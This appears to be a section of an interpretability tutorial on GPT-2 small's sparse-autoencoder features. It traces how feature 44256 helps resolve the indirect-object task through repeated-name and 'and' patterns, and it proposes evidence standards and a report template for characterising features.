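The autoencoder is trained on the heads' outputs before W_O, so each decoder direction divides into 12 slices, one per head. Kissane and colleagues estimate each head's share of a feature by dividing the length of its slice by the sum of all 12 lengths. For feature 44256, Neuronpedia gives head 5 a share of 0.54, and no other head has more than 0.08. Head 5 is an induction head, so when a token repeats, it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy.

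The rest of the public record is less helpful. The only description, written by gpt-4o-mini, is "proper nouns and names in various contexts". Neither the promoted tokens, such as " Unloaded" (1.81) and "aida" (1.76), nor the suppressed ones have a visible theme. The density is 0.914%, and the page lists no activating examples. Someone relying only on this information would probably record a vague feature for names.

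### What its examples suggest

Kissane and colleagues read the feature's activating examples and concluded that it fires on a repeated token when its earlier occurrence followed "and". In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it would fire on the second "John". They describe their investigation as shallow.

A standard description could easily miss such a pattern, because the earlier copy may lie outside the snippet, and even when it is visible, the marks don't indicate it.

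The paper gives examples of a related feature, index 7803 in the layer-3 dictionary, and pairs each with the earlier text that contributed most to the activation. The feature fires on "Flores" in a text where "and Flores" appeared earlier, and on "Tom" in another where "and Tom" did. Other examples involve "or", "&", and words that are not names, such as "extension".

The examples also show an error in the paper's description of feature 7803 as activating on a repeated token "previously followed by" "and" or "or". In the printed snippets, the conjunction comes before the earlier copy of the token, which matches the figure's caption. Under the paper's description, the feature would activate on a repeated "Flores" after an earlier "Flores and" instead of "and Flores", so anyone who wrote test sentences from that description alone would get the order backwards.

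Neuronpedia's two descriptions of feature 7803 show how much the explainer's evidence matters. The usual method produced "references to specific names and entities, particularly related to people, locations, and environmental terms", which doesn't explain why the feature fires. A method called `oai_attention-head`, whose name suggests that the explainer sees where the head attends, produced a description that does explain it, by mentioning repeated uses of the same word.

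### Interventions on the indirect-object task

Kissane and colleagues looked for features that affect the task before interpreting them, instead of starting from the examples. They began by checking whether the dictionaries were good enough for these prompts. Replacing an attention layer's output with its reconstruction barely changed the average logit difference in layers 1 to 6 but lowered it in layers 0, 7 and 8. In the last layers it raised the difference, but the KL divergence was also high, which suggests that the reconstruction had damaged the predictions in other ways.

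They then ablated the layer-5 features one at a time at the second mention of the giver, keeping the error term in place. Hundreds of features fire at that position on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Which ones mattered depended on the order of the names:

| Prompt | Features with the largest effects | What they seem to detect |
|---|---|---|
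| "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" | 44256 | A repeated token that earlier came after "and" |
| "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" | 7515 and 27535 | A repeated token that earlier came before "and" |

A fall of 0.2 cuts the odds in favour of the correct name by about 18%. That effect is modest, but larger than the effect of any of the other features. The edits weren't matched for size, so part of the gap may come from how strongly the three features fire.

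Wang and colleagues had found that certain heads, which they called S-inhibition heads, make the name movers attend less to the giver's name. In a second intervention, Kissane and colleagues used path patching to change each feature's contribution only where it enters these heads. The same three features stood out, which narrowed down the route through which they act.

The researchers then tested their interpretation of the three features with a new experiment. They reasoned that if the model tracks whether the repeated name came before or after "and", other details of the prompt should matter little. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the name's second mention with outputs from altered prompts. On the scale below, 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is the difference with those outputs set to zero.

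| Alteration | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions | 93% |
| " plus" instead of " and" | 67.8% |
| " with" instead of " and" | 46.9% |
| " alongside" instead of " and" | 43.6% |
| A comma instead of " and" | 34.5% |
| " besides" instead of " and" | 33.2% |
| " including" instead of " and" | 28.9% |

The first alteration does little harm, even though it changes nearly everything except the name's position relative to "and". Replacing only "and" does far more harm. This is strong evidence against the main rival hypothesis, that the model simply tracks the order of the names, because replacing "and" leaves that order unchanged.

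The description "and" may still be too narrow. " plus" keeps more than twice as much of the difference as " including", perhaps because it joins two names as "and" does. The layer-3 examples with "or" and "&" also suggest a broader description. The percentages support the interpretation of feature 44256, but they measure the whole output of two attention layers rather than the feature itself.

### How the feature helps to choose the name

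A feature whose promoted tokens are meaningless can still affect the answer through later attention heads. Kissane and colleagues traced one such path, from the layer-5 features through S-inhibition head 6 in block 8 to name-mover head 9 in block 9. They calculated how much each layer-5 feature changes the name mover's attention to the name after "and", and which features at that name the name mover responds to. For the second calculation, they used Bloom's layer-9 dictionary, where two features, 16927 and 4444, seem to fire on names after "and".

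When the giver comes after "and", features 44256 and 3047 lower attention to that name, which helps the model choose the other one. When the giver comes before "and", features 7515 and 27535 raise attention to the name after "and", which is then the right answer. These four features paired with the two from Bloom's dictionary explain 62% of the variance in the path's attention scores over 100 prompts. Everything involving an error term explains about 15%.

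Feature 44256 fires when a token repeats an earlier one that came after "and". On prompts of this kind, it causes a name mover head to attend less to the name after "and", which makes the model more likely to answer with the other person's name.

Feature 3047 seems to detect the same thing, but it wasn't among the three with large ablation effects. The two may be redundant. The paper also found features for repeated tokens near "and" in layers 3 and 6, which may compensate for a missing layer-5 feature.

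The first half remains weaker than the second. The feature fires on 0.914% of ordinary tokens, and the top examples can't show how many of those are repeated tokens, or how many had an earlier copy after "and". A good first test would be to compare "Mary and John left. John" with "John and Mary left. John". Repeating the test with pairs such as "salt and pepper" would then help show whether the token has to be a name.

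The same researchers tested both halves more fully for a feature in a two-layer model. The feature fires on a token if "board" came right after that token earlier in the text. It doesn't fire on "chalk" in a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard, even though "board" is the obvious next word, unless "chalkboard" has already appeared in the text.

A program that searched a million tokens for this pattern found 68 places where the feature should have fired but didn't, and in all of them "board" was clearly not the expected next word. Calculating recall would also require the number of hits. Ablating the feature over 10 million tokens raised the loss, and 82% of the increase came from places where "board" was the correct next token.

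### What each combination of evidence permits

The claims that a researcher can make depend on which kinds of evidence are available together:

| Evidence | Permitted claim | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Located: full identifier, with a published activation reproduced | "This is feature 44256 in this dictionary." | Any claim about what it represents |
| Located and described: a description, top examples or logit weights | "The feature may respond to X", or "its decoder direction directly favours Y" | "The feature detects X." |
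| Located, described and tested on inputs: a sample across activation levels, minimal pairs and a separate sample for recall | "On this kind of text, the feature fires on X with this precision and recall." | "The model uses the feature to predict Y." |
| Located, described and tested on outputs: ablation or steering on new prompts, with controls | "On these prompts, the feature contributes to Y." | "This is the model's feature for X." |
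| Located, described and tested on both | "On this kind of text, the feature fires on X and contributes to Y." | "This is the only place where the model represents X." |

Feature 2896 has been located, described and checked with a few informal input tests. Feature 44256 has also been tested for its effect on the model's outputs, although without controls of matched size. These tests support its effect on the indirect-object task well, but its behaviour on ordinary text is still a hypothesis.

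### A report template

A short record of the evidence lets other people check a characterisation and see what is missing. The template below has eight entries, filled in for feature 2896 using Neuronpedia and Bloom and Lin's post. Writing "not measured" is more useful than leaving a blank, which could also mean that someone ran a test and left out the result.

| Entry | What to record | Feature 2896 |
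|---|---|---|
| Full identifier | Model, release, layer, hook point and index | gpt2-small, gpt2sm-res-jb, layer 8, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, 2896 |
| Description and origin | Both halves, with who or what wrote them and from which evidence | Fires on punctuation after a male pronoun (Bloom and Lin, from top examples and their own prompts). Directly favours words for men over words for women (logit weights). Two automatic descriptions disagree with each other and don't mention gender. |
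| Sampling | Corpus, passage length and how the examples were chosen | Top examples from OpenWebText in 128-token passages, plus a few written prompts. No sample across activation levels. |
| Precision and recall | Both figures, with the number of examples and the kind of text | Not measured. The density of 0.711% rules out punctuation in general. |
| Intervention | Type, positions, prompts, measure and size of effect | None reported in either source. Proposed: ablation and copied activations on matched "he" and "she" prompts. |
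| Controls | Matched features, unrelated tokens and prompts that should show no effect | None yet. Proposed: 19 features with edits of similar size, and " Monday" against " Tuesday". |
| Counterexamples | Texts or tokens that don't fit, including near misses | "redients" among the suppressed tokens. No text that contradicts the description is on record, but there has been no systematic search. |
| Confidence | A separate judgement for each half, with the reason | High that the decoder direction separates words for men from words for women. Moderate that the feature often fires on punctuation after a male pronoun. Low for any claim about what GPT-2-small uses it for. |
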